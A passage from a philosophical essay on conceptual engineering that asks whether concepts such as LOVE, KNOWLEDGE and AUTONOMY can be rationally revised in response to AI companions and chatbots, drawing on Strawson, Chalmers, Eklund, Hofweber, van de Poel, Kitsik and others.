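The visitor can ask the townspeople what their way of life has to do with love. If they answer that this is how people love now, they are applying LOVE to their companions. Nothing is wrong with the concept if the companions meet its conditions, and if they don't, there is little love in the town. If the townspeople avoid the concept and say only that they are content, attached and seldom lonely, the visitor can agree and point out that they have not said anything about love. Whatever they report about their lives shows at most that less falls under LOVE than before.

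The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Anyone who says that AI has overturned the concept has to show that what people get from chatbots bears on knowledge, and needs the concept KNOWLEDGE to do so. This argument differs from Strawson's charge that people who revise a concept change the subject. On this argument, people could take up a new concept, but a change of practice could not give them a reason to.

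The argument is right that a concept is not a statement and so cannot be refuted, but people can replace a concept that no longer works well without refuting it. Doctors in the 1960s used DEATH to recognize that a patient on a ventilator was a hard case, and they could still complain that they could no longer use the concept to decide when to stop treatment. People can also discuss a concept without using it, a distinction Eklund draws in *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation* (2024). The townspeople could say that they have stopped asking whether a partner loves them because the answer no longer helps them decide anything. This is a complaint about the concept, so the visitor can't dismiss it as irrelevant.

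So the argument works only for concepts that people cannot step back from in this way. Philosophers have proposed several, some on much stronger grounds than others.

### Strawson's core

Peter Strawson wrote in *Individuals* (1959) that "there is a massive central core of human thinking which has no history". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, the core includes the concepts of body, person, space, time and causation. Strawson thought that all human beings share these concepts and that nobody can justify them by appealing to anything more basic.

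He argued for this by showing how much else depends on them. For example, he held that someone can ascribe pain to herself only if she is prepared to ascribe it to others. To do that, she has to pick out the others, and she could not pick out minds that had no location. She therefore needs the concept of a person as a single thing with both a body and experiences.

This is a serious argument about PERSON, but it does not extend to LOVE. Strawson's claim that the core never changes is also a claim about history. Even if people have never revised the most fundamental features of CAUSATION, they might one day have a good reason to.

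Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) deals more directly with love. It contrasts the participant standpoint, from which we feel gratitude or resentment towards other people, with the objective standpoint, from which we see them as something to manage or treat. Strawson held that a wholly objective attitude excludes, among other things, the love that two adults can feel for each other. He thought that even the truth of determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything we do, could not make us give up the participant standpoint, because its attitudes are too deep a part of being human.

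Strawson was writing about attitudes, so his argument does not show that the concept LOVE is safe from chatbots. People who cannot stop loving one another could still revise the concept they use to sort their feelings, just as people who cannot stop falling ill have revised most of their concepts of disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about Strawson's later reply to scepticism, which is that people's inability to accept a sceptic's conclusion does not explain what is wrong with it.

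### Bedrock concepts and fixed points

David Chalmers's test of dropping the disputed word does not always work. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011) he describes a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about whether an act is right. If they give up "right", they can restate the disagreement with "ought". If they also give up "ought", they may have no words left to state it, although they plainly still disagree. Chalmers says that they have reached a bedrock concept, meaning that no more basic concept could clarify the dispute. He thinks the same may happen in disputes about whether mice are conscious, or whether anything exists besides particles.

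Chalmers warns that people can seldom appeal to bedrock. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle but still argue about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word. KNOWLEDGE seems to be more like CAR than like OUGHT. He distinguishes a low standard for knowing, which people often meet, from a high one, which they never meet. A sceptic who says that nobody knows anything may have the high standard in mind, while an opponent has the low one. If so, they would do better to discuss how much each standard matters.

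LOVE does not seem to be a bedrock concept either, though Chalmers does not discuss it here. If Noguchi and a friend disagree about whether Klaus loves her, they can drop the word "love" and argue about whether Klaus feels anything. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, they may be unable to restate that question in more basic terms, so LOVE may depend on a bedrock concept without being one.

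Even a bedrock concept could be open to revision. Eklund points out that Chalmers is asking which words people can do without while still saying the same thing. If they would lose something by giving up a bedrock expression, perhaps they should accept the loss.

In 2015, Eklund argued that some roles in our thinking can be filled by only one concept. He called such concepts conceptual fixed points and gave TRUTH, EXISTS and OUGHT as examples.

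Suppose explorers meet a people who look at a dry riverbed and say something the explorers translate as "the river is not dry". It would be far more sensible for the explorers to conclude that they have mistranslated "not" than that these people aim at something other than truth when they make assertions. Eklund doubts that there could be a concept that did for other people what TRUTH does for us and yet applied to different things.

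The argument about EXISTS depends on inference. We can infer "a table exists" from "this is a table", and any concept of existence has to allow such inferences. A community whose concept of existence excluded tables would therefore also have to reject "this is a table", so it would differ from us even on sentences that never mention existence.

The choice between OUGHT and a rival concept is hard to state. The rival, OUGHT*, would guide action in the same way but recommend different acts. If people ask which concept they ought to use, the answer may be OUGHT, and if they ask which they ought* to use, it may be OUGHT*. There seems to be no neutral way to ask. Eklund is attracted to the view that no such rival is possible.

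He also stresses that this would prove little. Even if a person has no alternative to the concept she uses for one of these roles, she could still ask whether she needs any concept for that role.

### Hofweber on negation

The visitor's argument requires the stronger claim that swapping one concept for another would be irrational. Hofweber (2022), in *Inescapable concepts*, calls a concept inescapable if a person cannot rationally, by her own standards, replace it with another for the purpose of inquiry. A concept can be inescapable even if a blow to the head might rid someone of it, which wouldn't be a rational replacement, or a bribe might make it rational to switch, which wouldn't be for the purpose of inquiry. Practical difficulty doesn't make a concept inescapable. Van de Poel thinks that generic concepts are hard to redesign, but people can have good reason to change something that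 is hard to change.

To replace a concept, in this sense, is to use another in its place. A person can do this without losing the old concept. Whether a concept is inescapable for her depends entirely on her own standards, so it can be inescapable for her even if other people have never had it.

Hofweber's first example is negation. Most people accept that if it is not true that Maria isn't at home, then she is at home. Classical logic treats this as a general rule, on which "not-not-p" always implies "p". Intuitionists, a school of mathematicians and logicians, reject the general rule. They hold, for example, that someone who has refuted "there is no such number" has not yet shown that there is one, because she hasn't produced it. Hofweber assumes that the two sides have different concepts of negation. If an intuitionist asks a classical reasoner to switch, she can reply as follows:

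1. Suppose that not-not-p is true.
2. Then not-not-p.
3. By the rule I already accept, p.
4. So p is true.
5. The rule therefore never leads from a truth to a falsehood, which means that it is valid.
6. If I switched, I would lose a valid form of reasoning.
7. So I should not switch.

The argument has no premises that new evidence could undermine, so it seems to show that she should never switch.

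Hofweber admits that this looks like begging the question, but answers that she uses the classical rule without ever assuming that classical logic is correct. He also sees a problem with our ordinary rules for the word "true". One can defend them in the same way, but together with classical logic they produce contradictions, as "this sentence is false" illustrates. He leaves open whether the argument succeeds. If it does, he says, an intuitionist would be equally irrational to switch to classical negation.

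### Hofweber on OUGHT

The argument about OUGHT starts from what a person ought to do all things considered, including morality and her own interests. We can imagine a concept, OUGHT*, that matches OUGHT except that it gives no weight to promises made to people who have since died. Suppose a woman promised her father before he died that she would visit her uncle every week. She ought to visit her uncle, but it is not the case that she ought* to.

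If she adopted OUGHT*, she would ask herself what she ought* to do. If she reasoned perfectly and acted on her conclusion, she would stop visiting, and her uncle would sit alone. By the concept she has now, that would be wrong, so she has a reason to refuse the switch. Hofweber thinks she would have the same reason to refuse any rival concept if she recognised that following it would mean acting differently.

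Hofweber sketches similar arguments for FACT and NUMBER. Inquiry aims at truth, and truth is connected to facts, so anyone who replaced FACT with FACT* would aim at truth* and would no longer be engaged in inquiry as we understand it. For NUMBER, he says that asking whether there is a better concept is equivalent to asking whether the number of better concepts is greater than zero. Someone who gave up NUMBER, and with it the related concept of there being something, could therefore no longer ask whether any of her concepts needed improving.

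This last argument is less convincing. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which seems to exclude one, and he had no zero. But he could still ask whether there were any primes beyond those on a given list. People seem able to change their concept of number a good deal and still ask whether something exists.

One might also suspect that such arguments show only that people are stuck with their concepts, since someone who grew up with FACT* would find it just as inescapable. The published version of Hofweber's *Inescapable Concepts* (2023) answers that a person who asks whether her concept is a trap has to ask in her own terms. She wants to know which concept is better for inquiry, not for inquiry*, and for that purpose FACT is better. Hofweber accepts that people who started with FACT* are trapped, "and so much the worse for them". The existence of other concepts does not take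 away her entitlement to use her own, just as the existence of other ways of perceiving gives her no reason to distrust her eyes.

They could say the same about us. That may not trouble someone who only wants to know whether she may keep her concept. But it means she cannot use the argument to persuade anyone who has already changed concepts, such as the townspeople with their companions.

### Cappelen's and Eklund's replies

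Near the end of *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen considers whether some concepts are too basic to revise. In a passage that Eklund quotes, he recommends the working hypothesis "that all representational devices can be revised". He argues that Chalmers's bedrock expressions and Eklund's fixed points are not exceptions. Eklund replies that neither he nor Chalmers said such concepts could not be revised.

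Cappelen's hypothesis is a sensible place to start, because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims an exception. But people might be able to revise a concept without being able to do so rationally, and Hofweber denies that they could rationally revise inescapable concepts.

Eklund himself objects to the argument about negation. He invents a connective, #, such that "P # Q" is true whatever P and Q say. The step from "P" to "P # Q" is therefore valid, but someone who gave up #, and with it this form of reasoning, would be no worse off. So avoiding the loss of a valid rule is not by itself a decisive reason to keep a concept.

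Eklund objects to the argument about OUGHT by imagining someone who knows that she reasons badly with that concept. For example, a gambler might talk himself into one more bet whenever he weighs everything up. He might do what he ought to do more often if he used a cruder concept, OUGHT*, on which nobody ought* ever to bet. He would then have a reason, stated in terms of OUGHT, to deliberate with OUGHT*.

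Eklund also has a more general objection, which he calls the acquisition argument. Learning a new concept is not irrational, and may even be useful, like owning an extra tool. Suppose the woman with the lonely uncle learns OUGHT* as well as OUGHT. She can now argue from OUGHT that she ought to go on using OUGHT, and from OUGHT* that she ought* to use OUGHT*. This leaves her at a stalemate, and the fact that she learned OUGHT first does not seem to break it.

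Work by Matthew Vermaire (2021) suggests a limit to this argument. Perhaps saying that a person ought to do something commits the speaker to approving of it, and denying that the person ought to do it commits the speaker to withholding approval. If OUGHT* carries the same commitments, a woman who says that she ought to visit her uncle, but denies that she ought* to, is committed both to approving of the visit and to not approving of it. She can have both concepts without being irrational, but she cannot use both to judge the same visit.

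Eklund notes that Vermaire is cautious about this. Eklund also doubts it, because it seems possible to approve of an act, such as giving up a seat to a stranger, without thinking that anyone ought to do it. Even if Vermaire's suggestion is correct, it shows only that the woman has to choose between the concepts, not that she has to choose OUGHT.

The most important objection for love and knowledge is that a concept is indispensable only relative to a purpose. Someone whose main aim is never to infer a falsehood from a truth may need classical negation, while someone who wants many true beliefs quickly might do better with rough rules that occasionally lead to contradictions. If every purpose counted, every concept would be inescapable, since even UNICORN is needed for thinking about unicorns. Eklund therefore suggests that a concept sets an unconditional limit to revision only if it is indispensable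 for a purpose that one cannot rationally give up.

There may be such purposes. David Enoch and Joshua Schechter have argued that reason requires everyone to pursue some projects, such as explaining the world and deliberating about what to do. But Eklund points out that whether these projects make a concept indispensable depends on how we describe them. If the project is explanation exactly as we now understand it, then our concept EXPLANATION is indispensable for it, but people might rationally take up a slightly different project. If the project is anything broadly like explanation, it is harder to give up, but a slightly different concept would serve it.

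### Witches and chastity

Hofweber and Eklund discuss logical and normative concepts, but neither tests the argument on a concept that most people have discarded. That would be a good way to find out how many concepts the argument would protect from being given up.

A magistrate in 1640 believes that some of his neighbours harm others by magic, with the devil's help. A friend proposes that he replace the concept WITCH with WITCH*, which applies to anyone whose neighbours believe this about her. The magistrate can answer that if he used WITCH*, he would arrest people who aren't witches and miss some who are. He is right that WITCH* is a poor tool for finding witches.

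But he could also use WITCH, together with concepts such as TRUTH and EVIDENCE, to ask whether there are any witches. Educated people eventually concluded that there were none. The British Parliament still used the concept in the Witchcraft Act of 1735, which ended prosecutions for witchcraft and punished people who pretended to practise it. We still have the concept and use it to say that nobody was ever a witch, but few people now use it to classify their neighbours.

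CHASTITY is a harder test, because many people were chaste. Suppose a headmistress in the 1960s judges young women by their chastity, and her niece suggests judging them instead by whether they are honest and considerate with their partners. The headmistress replies that this change would lead her astray, because she would then approve of unchaste conduct. She adds that the contraceptive pill has only made chastity rarer, which is no criticism of it. Her first remark has the same form as Hofweber's argument about OUGHT, and her second is the visitor's argument about love.

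Her niece can accept all this and ask why it should matter whether people are chaste. They can discuss what the concept was for without judging anyone's conduct by CHASTITY. Perhaps it protected women from being left alone with a child, and perhaps the pill has made that protection less necessary. The headmistress may have a good answer, as many religious people believe, but she will have to give it, because the argument about being led astray doesn't answer her niece's question.

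OUGHT is different, because whether to go on using OUGHT is a question about what one ought to do. Hofweber notices that all his candidates are connected to the question of whether to replace a concept, though he leaves open whether this helps to find others. The case of CHASTITY suggests that it does. His pattern of argument protects a concept only if people need that concept to ask whether they should replace it. The visitor's argument has no such restriction, and if it worked for LOVE it would have worked for CHASTITY.

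Hofweber does not apply his argument to KNOWLEDGE, LOVE or AUTONOMY. Applying it to them goes beyond anything he or Eklund has claimed, so neither philosopher is responsible for the results.

### Knowing and knowing*

Let KNOWLEDGE* be KNOWLEDGE without the requirement of belief, so that a chatbot with no beliefs can know* the capital of Peru. An inquirer might object that she wants to know things, and that if she adopted KNOWLEDGE* she would settle for knowing* them. But when she finds an answer on good grounds, she normally believes it, so she also knows what she knows*. She would use the two concepts differently mainly when talking about machines, which would not harm her own inquiries.

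Other rival concepts would mislead her. Suppose KNOWLEDGE* covered any answer from a usually reliable source, including the occasional false one. She might then know* that her train leaves at nine when it actually leaves at eight. If inquiry aims at truth, as Hofweber says, she has an excellent reason to reject this concept.

TRUTH protects her here. So Hofweber's pattern seems to protect part of KNOWLEDGE, namely the requirement that what a person knows be true. But it leaves people free to revise the requirements of belief and justification to suit their purposes, including Craig's purpose of picking out good informants.

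People could ask whether to keep KNOWLEDGE without using that concept. One could reply that they would want to know which concept is better, but they could ask instead which view is true and how strong the evidence for it is. *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation* even suggests that knowledge* might turn out to be more important than knowledge, and a better subject for philosophers to study. That may be wrong, but it is easy to understand, whereas the claim that people should believe what is true* instead of what is true is much harder to understand.

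### Loving and loving*

Let LOVE* be like LOVE except that feelings don't matter. Anyone or anything that reliably acts lovingly towards a person loves* her, so Klaus may well love* Noguchi. If someone invites a woman to adopt LOVE*, she can object that she wants a partner who loves her. If she looked for a partner who loved* her, she might find exactly that and still end up with one who felt nothing.

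This argument has the same form as the one about OUGHT, and many people will find it just as strong. It also fits the case of the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who doubted that her companion really liked her, since being loved* would not have reassured her.

The argument is weaker for people who don't want what she wants. A widower of eighty who had a long and happy marriage might decide that kindness and conversation are enough for him now. That would not be irrational, and he could decide by asking what would make his remaining years good, without asking what counts as love. A person who still makes decisions cannot so easily give up asking what to do. Even so, the widower's choice would not show that anything was wrong with LOVE, since he could still use the concept to explain to his daughter what he was no longer looking for.

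Eklund's difficulty about describing purposes arises here too. The widower is a counterexample to the claim that people cannot rationally give up the search for love exactly as we now understand it. If the claim is instead about the search for some kind of closeness, it will fit more people, but LOVE* might serve that search well enough.

Hofweber's definition also fits LOVE poorly, because he counts only reasons that concern how well a concept captures reality. People use LOVE to describe one another, but they also use it to make commitments and to decide whose grief deserves sympathy. Most proposals to revise LOVE start from these other uses. Even if LOVE were inescapable for the purpose of inquiry, such proposals could still be reasonable.

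The acquisition argument works better for LOVE than for OUGHT. Suppose a girl learns LOVE* from growing up with an AI companion and LOVE from her grandparents. Her companion falls short of LOVE because it feels nothing, and her grandfather falls short of LOVE* because he adored his wife but rarely showed it. On Vermaire's point, she would have to choose between the two concepts only if they committed her to conflicting attitudes, and they need not. She could use LOVE* to decide who to spend an evening with, and LOVE to consider who she would hurt by leaving.

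### Being autonomous and being autonomous*

At first, the case for keeping AUTONOMY seems stronger. Let a person be autonomous* if she is content with how her decisions are made, whoever or whatever makes them. Ana, the young doctor who is happy to adopt her AI assistant's diagnoses, is autonomous* at work. Suppose she considers judging her whole life by AUTONOMY* from now on.

Hofweber's argument about the concept of agency gives Ana a reason to keep AUTONOMY. He suggests that it would be irrational to do something now that would end one's future reflection on what to do. If Ana cared only about being autonomous*, she might hand over one decision after another, remain content throughout, and end up unable to reconsider. His test also depends on what is rational by a person's own lights, so Ana has to use her own judgement to apply it, and therefore exercises some autonomy in deciding whether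 to give up AUTONOMY.

But Ana can exercise autonomy without using the concept. A farmer may run his life by his own judgement and never think about autonomy. She could therefore give up AUTONOMY and go on thinking for herself. She might be slower to notice if she stopped thinking for herself, which is a good practical reason to keep the concept. The strength of that reason depends on the assistant and on whether she has friends who would notice for her.

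Levy reasons towards such a change when he proposes replacing intellectual autonomy with interdependence. He weighs arguments for himself in doing so, but Hofweber's pattern of argument shows at most that we cannot give up the idea of a person who can still ask what to do and act on her answer, not the much more demanding ideal of finding everything out alone.

### Concepts that people outlive

A concept could be inescapable for everyone alive and still disappear, because on Hofweber's account inescapability is a relation between a concept and a person who already has it. It doesn't limit what that person's children learn. Richardson's *Neo-Hegelian Idealism* (2025) raises a historicist objection to Hofweber's approach, and the example of CHASTITY suggests one way history could matter. The headmistress and many of her generation may never have found a reason to stop using the concept, but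 their grandchildren grew up judging people in other ways.

LOVE could disappear in the same way if children learned LOVE* first. Each grandparent might be right, by her own standards, to keep the old concept, but after sixty years hardly anyone would use it. This would not show that LOVE had become inapt, since a concept can die out while it is still useful to the people who have it. The grandchildren might have no objection to LOVE but never have needed to ask whether a partner felt anything.

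## Who can revise a concept, and when to keep it

Children may grow up with new concepts that nobody planned, but people who set out to change a concept are usually much less successful. Even Cappelen, who thinks that every concept is open to revision, doubts that anyone has much control over the result. Philosophers call this difficulty the implementation challenge. It is a practical problem, whereas Hofweber claims that replacing certain concepts would be irrational. The difficulty is much greater for some concepts than for others.

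### Control in a self-driving car

Van de Poel explains the difference by distinguishing generic from specific concepts. People use a generic concept, such as CONTROL, in many settings or for many purposes. A specific concept serves a limited purpose in one setting, and experts have often introduced it deliberately. The distinction is one of degree. DEMOCRATIC CONTROL, for example, is more specific than CONTROL but more generic than DEMOCRATIC ELECTORAL CONTROL. Specific concepts also differ from conceptions. Two conceptions of justice usually compete, whereas a heating engineer and a constitutional lawyer can each have their own concept of control without disagreeing.

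His main example is Veluwenkamp's work on self-driving cars, where the usual concept is operational control. A person has operational control of an outcome if and only if she can, or could, causally influence it. Suppose a woman is reading in the driver's seat when her car fails to notice a cyclist. She could have grabbed the wheel, so she had operational control of the collision. But so did the cyclist, who could have taken another street. The concept is therefore little help in deciding whom to blame, and a steering wheel does little to protect the cyclist if she has no time to use it.

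Veluwenkamp proposes MEANINGFUL HUMAN CONTROL instead. A person has it over a system if and only if the system tracks her reasons and its design ensures that she meets a "tracing condition", which comes from earlier work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Roughly, it must be possible to trace what the system does back to someone who understands its abilities and knows that others may hold her responsible for its effects. The car tracks the woman's reasons if it slows down near a school because children might run out, even while she is reading. But if the manufacturer told her that the car could handle anything, she doesn't understand its abilities, so she doesn't meet the tracing condition. An engineer can use this concept to decide what the car should respond to and what the company has to tell its customers.

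Van de Poel suggests that designers of a concept should also try it out and adjust it. In this case, they could check whether the concept helps crash investigators agree on who was responsible.

### Why nobody can redesign CONTROL

Outside the context of self-driving cars, people use CONTROL for very different purposes. Engineers distinguish closed-loop control, in which a device such as a thermostat adjusts to the results it produces, from open-loop control, which lacks this feedback. To keep a temperature within limits, they don't need to know whose reasons the thermostat tracks. Political philosophers use DEMOCRATIC CONTROL to evaluate institutions. Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, which includes voting and owning property, among ten basic human capabilities. Van de Poel first argues that a concept with so many functions gives a designer no clear target.

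Van de Poel's second argument is that CONTROL doesn't work separately from other concepts. People infer "it wasn't her fault" from "she had no control over it", so anyone who changed what counts as control would also change whom people blame. He therefore objects to collecting requirements from all these uses and looking for a definition that meets most of them, because this would treat CONTROL in isolation. By contrast, the designer of a specific concept can treat the surrounding concepts as fixed, much as the designer of a kettle takes the mains voltage for granted.

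The third argument is that people have more power to revise specific concepts than general ones. A car company can write MEANINGFUL HUMAN CONTROL into its specifications, but nobody can tell everyone how to use "control", and most people would find it hard to explain what they mean by it now. This is also a difference of degree, because specific concepts can come to be used in ways their designers did not intend. *Forward-Looking Concept Functions and the Function/Accident Distinction* warns that a concept designed for one function may develop "a life of its own". For instance, "brain-dead" is now a common insult.

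Van de Poel asks who would have the authority to redesign a generic concept. Doctors have some standing to define a concept that they will use for a shared purpose. A government might claim that being elected gives it similar standing to redesign a concept such as LIBERTY. But citizens disagree politically about liberty, and van de Poel thinks it would be technocratic and ultimately authoritarian for a government to settle that disagreement by redesigning the concept.

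He concedes that perhaps no single argument shows that designing generic concepts is impossible. The second and third make success unlikely, while the first and fourth give reasons not to try. The second is weaker than it looks, because specific concepts are also connected to others, as BRAIN DEATH is to DEATH. Still, together the arguments explain fairly well why committees have successfully defined PLANET and BRAIN DEATH but nobody has successfully redefined FREEDOM.

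Nado might answer that we should then rely on specific concepts wherever we can. Van de Poel agrees that specific concepts are useful but thinks people also need generic ones, especially when something new turns up. The first people to ask who controls a driverless car had no concept of control specific to such cars, but the generic concept CONTROL allowed them to ask. Generic concepts also help people compare practices. Someone who knows that voters need a way to remove a government may think to ask whether passengers can stop the car.

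Generic concepts change, and people can try to influence how. Van de Poel compares this to changing a transport system. Nobody can design a whole country's transport from scratch the way a company designs a car, so a city can only build something like a cycle lane and see what happens. He applies the comparison to Haslanger's definition of WOMAN in terms of oppression. If she wanted everyone to adopt the definition, she has failed. But the philosopher Mark Pinder suggests that she may have offered it to jolt people into noticing injustice. On that reading she could succeed even if nobody adopted the definition, and any lasting change to WOMAN would be an indirect result she could not have specified in advance.

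### Marriage, autonomy, knowledge and love on the scale

Van de Poel does not rank these four concepts, but his criteria suggest a rough order.

MARRIAGE is the most specific of these concepts, at least as registrars use it. Like DEATH, it has a professional version and an everyday one. The professional version is a legal concept that determines who inherits, who pays which taxes and who counts as next of kin, and legislators can change it. The everyday concept also covers what a priest blesses and what two people who have been together for thirty years mean when they say they are as good as married. When legislators admitted same-sex couples to the legal institution, they could only hope that neighbours and relatives would also come to regard those couples as married.

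AUTONOMY is generic on both counts. People apply it to patients, teenagers, regions of Spain and robot vacuum cleaners, and they want something different from it each time. INTELLECTUAL AUTONOMY is more specific, since it is mainly philosophers who use it, to name one trait of good thinkers. Levy could probably get rid of that concept by persuading a few hundred colleagues, but it would be far harder to persuade parents to stop wanting their children to think for themselves.

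Van de Poel's two criteria give different results for KNOWLEDGE. If Craig is right, the concept has one main function, picking out good informants, so a designer would know what to aim for. But people use it in nearly every setting, from kitchens to courtrooms, which is enough to make it generic. It is also closely connected with BELIEF, EVIDENCE and blame. Specialists have had more success with narrower concepts. Lawyers, for example, say that a person has constructive knowledge of a fact if she ought to have known it, whether or not she did.

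LOVE seems to be the most generic of the four concepts. People use it to make promises, to console one another, and to explain why a friend has moved abroad, and no profession has authority over it. Psychologists have defined types of love for their questionnaires, but hardly anyone else uses those definitions. If relationships with chatbots do cause trouble, the manageable response is to create a specific concept for researchers or family courts and leave LOVE unchanged.

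### Changing people's concepts for their own good

Suppose some psychologists overcome these obstacles. They worry that lonely people who say "my companion loves me" will conclude that it will look after them. So they persuade soap-opera writers, dictionary editors and popular streamers to use "love" only for beings that can feel. They don't tell the audience, because they expect the new usage to work better if nobody argues about it.

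In *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, Kitsik (2022) argues that such projects can be a troubling form of epistemic paternalism, interfering with people's inquiries or beliefs for their own epistemic good without consulting them. A standard example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors give such evidence too much weight. The definition also covers someone who says it is three o'clock when it is 2.58, so Kitsik focuses on the narrower set of cases where people deliberately use assumptions about how someone's mind works to shape that person's beliefs, when they could have informed or reasoned with the person instead.

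For example, a doctor who wants a patient to agree to an operation might say she has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, because a 1 per cent chance of dying sounds worse. The doctor could have recommended the operation openly and given his reasons. If the patient found out why he chose that wording, she could reasonably feel that he had intruded on a decision that was hers to make. Kitsik accepts that another patient might reasonably not mind. But she thinks the possibility of a reasonable complaint is already a reason against the practice, though other reasons may outweigh it.

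People can influence others' beliefs by changing their concepts, because concepts encourage some inferences and draw attention to some things over others. The old slur "boche" encouraged people to infer that someone was cruel from his being German. Campaigners could weaken that inference by making the word unacceptable, without arguing about Germans. Haslanger's definition of WOMAN, if people adopted it, would make them notice inequality between the sexes more often. In both cases, campaigners could present their evidence instead.

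Many philosophers already do this. Haslanger published her arguments, and readers were free to reject them. But others recommend less open methods. Rachel Sterken suggests talking as if a word already had its new meaning, and Christian Nimtz thinks it may be enough to convince the few speakers everyone else follows. A practical reason for such methods is that, as Edouard Machery and Eugen Fischer point out, people have limited conscious control over their concepts, so someone who sincerely adopts a new definition may go on drawing the old inferences. To change how even a small group thinks, campaigners may have to change how a large population talks, and they can't reason with everyone in it.

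One defence of these campaigns is that something will shape people's concepts anyway. A company that trains its companion to say "I love you" may already be influencing how its customers use the word, and it does so for profit. Kitsik replies that, instead of running such a campaign or doing nothing, well-meaning campaigners can explain how words steer people's thoughts, make their own suggestions, and leave the decision to others. She is also unconvinced by the defence that many people would be glad to have someone look after their concepts. Plenty of people like hugs from strangers, but that doesn't entitle anyone to hug a stranger without asking.

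The more promising defence of interference is that other people have something at stake. A judge who withholds evidence from jurors protects the defendant as well as improving the jurors' beliefs. But this defence needs limits. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford argued that any false belief may spread and eventually do harm. Kitsik points out that if that were enough to justify interference, it would be acceptable to play lectures on quantum mechanics to people while they slept.

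Kitsik compares two imaginary campaigns. One aims to stop people from using rape as a metaphor for losing at sport, because the metaphor suggests that victims are humiliated and should have fought harder. The other presses institutions to adopt Haslanger's definitions of gender terms, and dismisses objections as conservative backlash. Kitsik thinks the first campaign is probably justified even if many people never hear the arguments for it, because the ideas it opposes are plainly false and demonstrably harmful, and the metaphor is painful for victims. She thinks the second campaign is harder to justify, because people can reasonably disagree about whether inequality is what they should notice every time someone mentions a woman.

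The psychologists' campaign about love looks more like the second. Many users of AI companions know that they are talking to software, and those who don't could be told. The psychologists might also be wrong about whether a companion can feel anything, in which case they would be teaching people to overlook its feelings. This is closer to John Stuart Mill's objection that paternalists make mistakes, which Kitsik treats as a separate problem. Some reformers may also not mean well. Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber, whom Kitsik cites, warn that a "Ministry of Conceptual Engineering" would let those in power manufacture the public's consent.

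Kitsik's argument protects only reasonably competent adults. Children learn nearly all their concepts without being consulted, and a two-year-old is too young to be asked whether she wants the concept LOVE. So the argument does not cover cases where adults, and now perhaps chatbots, teach children to talk differently, which is one of the main ways concepts change.

### Concepts built to last

Revising a concept is difficult and sometimes a mistake, so concepts that never needed revision would be useful. In *Undisruptable or stable concepts*, Lundgren (2024) argues that people can design such concepts. His evidence is a definition of information security that he had developed with Niklas Möller.

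Lundgren and Möller (2017), in *Defining Information Security*, criticise the standard definition, on which information is secure if and only if it remains confidential, intact and available to authorised users on demand. A time lock protects a file by making it temporarily unavailable, so the definition wrongly counts the file as insecure. The definition can also count a system as secure when it isn't. If someone kidnaps the children of a company's system administrator, every file remains confidential, intact and available until he makes her do something, but the system is already insecure. Lundgren and Möller propose that an object is secure for a stakeholder if and only if every agent has exactly the access to each part of it that is appropriate relative to that stakeholder. A time-locked file meets this definition if the lock suits the owner's needs. The company's system does not, because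 the kidnapper has indirect access that nobody at the company wants him to have.

A new technology could not easily produce a counterexample to this definition, which refers only to access and to what is appropriate for somebody. But one might object that the definition says too little, since an administrator deciding which passwords to cancel already knows that access should be appropriate. Lundgren and Möller answer that it has to be this open-ended, because every more substantial list of conditions fails for some organisation. They compare it to moral rightness, which philosophers have never managed to define by listing kinds of right act. To use the definition, an organisation has to work out what appropriate access means for its own files. Lundgren concedes in an abstract for the 2022 workshop *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies* that a stable concept to some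 extent "pushes the issues to the application of the concept".

Applying the method to DEATH shows how much this matters. Suppose doctors in 1950 had defined a dead person as someone whose body it is appropriate to treat as a corpse. That definition would not have needed revising when ventilators came into use, but it would have been useless to a doctor who needed to know whether it was yet appropriate to treat a patient on a ventilator that way. People would have had the same argument about the same patient, except that nobody would have called it an argument about the concept of death.

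Information security suits this method better, because an organisation can often say what it needs. People using the definition must also ask for whom something is secure. Edward Snowden was authorised to see many of the documents he took from the US National Security Agency. From the agency's point of view, his access had stopped being appropriate before he leaked anything, but many citizens would say he was the right person to have it. Someone who asked only whether the files were secure could easily miss that disagreement.

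### Resilience by degrees

Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, define conceptual resilience as a concept's ability to keep fulfilling its functions adequately under pressure. They think concepts have it to different degrees, and they regard Lundgren's stable concepts as an extreme case. A concept does not count as resilient just because it has lasted, just as we can't tell whether a building would survive an earthquake if it stands where there are none. PRIME NUMBER has worked well for centuries, but as far as they know, mathematicians have never had cause to challenge it.

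LIABILITY still serves to allocate responsibility for harm, but it covers fewer cases than it used to. Courts often ask whether a person acted intentionally or negligently. Where this is hard to prove or irrelevant, as when someone's dog causes damage, lawmakers have introduced STRICT LIABILITY, which requires no fault. Some people now propose it for harm done by AI systems.

Marchiori and Sta. Maria argue that a concept can be resilient by being either immutable or adaptable. CONTRACT more or less has to be immutable, because people who sign an agreement today need to know what it will commit them to in ten years. SUSTAINABILITY is adaptable, because people adjust it as they learn more about the environment. A concept can also be both, and people may describe the same concept in either way, as when followers of Plato see GOOD as immutable and followers of Confucius see it as adaptable.

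This vocabulary fits some of the cases well. MARRIAGE has been adaptable. KNOWLEDGE still requires truth, while people have adapted their standards of evidence, as mathematicians are doing with computer-checked proofs. But Marchiori and Sta. Maria offer no general way to measure how well a concept fulfils its functions, so we can't yet use their account to say whether LOVE is more resilient than AUTONOMY.

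A concept's resilience may not be desirable. The concept of race, for example, outlived the theory that there are natural kinds of people, partly because those who benefited from it kept finding new ways to justify it. Someone who wants to preserve a concept therefore has to argue that it is worth having.

### The Crow and the concept of merit

A 2026 editorial in the magazine The Point makes that argument for several concepts at once. It warns that AI could leave people without the concepts they need to discuss ethics, including the ethics of AI itself. It draws on Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006), about Plenty Coups, the last chief of the Crow nation. In his youth, Crow warriors won honour by "counting coups", for example by striking an armed enemy with a stick or stealing a horse tethered in his camp. The US government confined the Crow to a reservation in 1884 and outlawed warfare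 between tribes, and after that, taking a neighbour's horse was treated as a crime. Plenty Coups said of the time after the buffalo had gone, "After this nothing happened," and would not talk about his later life.

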